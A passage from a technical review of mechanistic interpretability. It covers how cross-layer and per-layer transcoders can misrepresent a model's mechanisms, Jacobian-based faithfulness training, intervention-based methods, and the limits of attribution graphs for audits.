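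Real language models show signs of the same bias. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top logit came from the first two layers. These patterns fit the theory but don't prove it, because a CLT is supposed to merge repeated features into early-layer ones.

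The two kinds of transcoder also explained one example differently. The MIT software licence contains the words "sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" from the words before it. Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs working together with features for selling. Suppressing the verb features made Gemma predict "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no such features and suggested that Gemma had memorised the text. The researchers accept that the CLT's explanation could be right for this prompt, but the intervention on the invented licence is decent evidence that the general mechanism exists somewhere in Gemma.

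### A feature for a single example

Even a transcoder for one layer can learn the wrong mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) starts with a layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. A transcoder can compute this exactly with two features for each number, $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and normally learns these features.

Olah then made one example, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The correct solution needs three active features for $p$. With $p$ making up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognises $p$ and writes all three numbers at once. This is sparser than the correct solution, but it doesn't match how the original layer works, which treats $p$ like any other input.

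Comparing Jacobians, which record how each output responds to each input, can reveal the problem even where the outputs match. In a simplified version, the special feature computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and copies the result to the first three outputs. For $p$, it correctly gives $(1, 1, 1)$. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original gives $(0.9, 1, 1)$ but the transcoder gives $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$, because their Jacobians at $p$ differ.

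Olah argues that transcoders have limited room for such errors because they have to match the original after every layer. Two sorting algorithms with the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. This argument is weaker for CLTs. They also have to match every layer's output, but one early feature can supply outputs for many layers, as in the XOR network.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the vectors that transcoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover in networks where each unit's true output vector is known. The transcoder's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the SAE's decoder. Learning to map a layer's input to its output evidently helps. But the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, so a replacement can reproduce a layer almost perfectly and still recover its units' output vectors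 only roughly.

### Training for faithfulness

If the Jacobians reveal the problem, training can try to match them. Olah adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians,

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{Transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

where the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. Computing the full tables would be very expensive, so he multiplies both by the same random vector and compares the results, which gives the right answer on average, up to a constant factor. In the toy model, this removed the special feature, though it left some of the others slightly distorted.

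Olah presents these results as preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder could match the original network's Jacobian more closely without explaining anything, by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain small responses unrelated to the current input.

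The number of active features also limits how well a transcoder can match the original model's Jacobian. With 88 active features, the transcoder's own Jacobian has rank at most 88, so its output can respond in at most 88 independent directions. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues) avoids this limit by replacing features with small matrices that switch on and off, each of which can respond in many directions. At the same level of sparsity, these matched the Jacobians of the 18-layer model substantially better than transcoders did. The match for transcoders seemed to get worse as they grew larger, although their reconstructions improve with size. The matrices are harder to interpret than features, because a matrix has no single output direction to label.

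Improving the Jacobians of ordinary transcoders may bring little benefit. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a sparse selection of the original network's own neurons already achieves most of the best Jacobian match that a transcoder could.

Other researchers train against interventions on whole layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses sparse adapters to make a base model reproduce a version trained for reasoning. With ten active features, the adapted model disagreed with the reasoning model's top token 9.2% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the base model. To check the internals, the researchers replaced some of the reasoning model's layers with adapted ones. When they trained without a term called the bridging loss, these mixed models made much worse predictions, even though the error in the hidden states stayed low. A low error in the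 hidden states evidently doesn't guarantee that an adapted layer can replace the original.

Interventions are central to how Bushnaq and colleagues train their parameter decomposition. For each input, a small network estimates how important each subcomponent is. Training then weakens or removes the unimportant ones in many combinations, including some chosen to do as much damage as possible, and penalises any resulting change in the original network's predictions.

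Testing combinations matters because two subcomponents can cancel. If one adds 5 to a logit and the other subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a simpler test. Removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both must be counted as important under this method. The method has an advantage over transcoders because its parts are pieces of the original network's weights, so switching one off means the same thing in both models. But longer searches for damaging combinations showed that its robustness is limited.

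Sun and Toneva use interventions during training to create networks with a known mechanism. They start with a small transformer compiled from a written program, then train a larger, randomly initialised one so that interchange interventions have matching effects in both. Researchers could use such networks to test transcoders, since they would already know the correct mechanism. The method can't provide a known mechanism for an existing language model, because nobody has the program to start from.

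### Hypotheses and audits

Coarse tests may well be enough for finding hypotheses, because a successful experiment in the original network is evidence even if the CLT is wrong about most other things. If an experiment fails, the researcher has lost some time and learned not to trust that part of the graph. Groups of features and rough directions suit this work because the hypotheses are usually rough too.

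An auditor often has to rely on parts of the graph that nobody has tested. Even after pruning, a graph can have tens of thousands of edges, each of which may feed several knock-on effects. If an auditor tests 20 predicted knock-on effects chosen at random and all 20 appear, the earlier sampling formula shows that up to about 14% of the predictions could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Even this weak limit requires random sampling, and researchers usually test the effects that interest them most.

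Missing steps are a particular problem for audits. An auditor may want to know whether a model works out an answer or recalls it, or whether its written reasoning matches what it computes. A CLT that turns several steps into one lookup would lead the auditor to the wrong answer to both questions, even though its outputs and reconstruction error might look excellent.

One reader of the XOR study objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that two networks could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, and an explanation that gave the wrong method would still be wrong. The objection is reasonable for an auditor who only wants to predict a model's behaviour, although the auditor would need the replacement and the original to agree on a very wide range of inputs. The method does matter to someone who plans to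 remove a dangerous ability by editing the model, because an edit is an intervention.

Editing a model can also make its replacement out of date. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a model's weights to change a single fact, then built attribution graphs with the original model's CLT. Over 20 trials, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts that asked for the edited fact, including paraphrases, and barely changed on prompts about other facts. The completeness score, which is more lenient, fell by only about 0.06 because the error nodes accounted for much of what the CLT could no longer explain. Training the CLT further on general text from the edited model didn't restore the replacement score. An auditor would therefore have to repeat the tests after each update, using prompts that the update affects.
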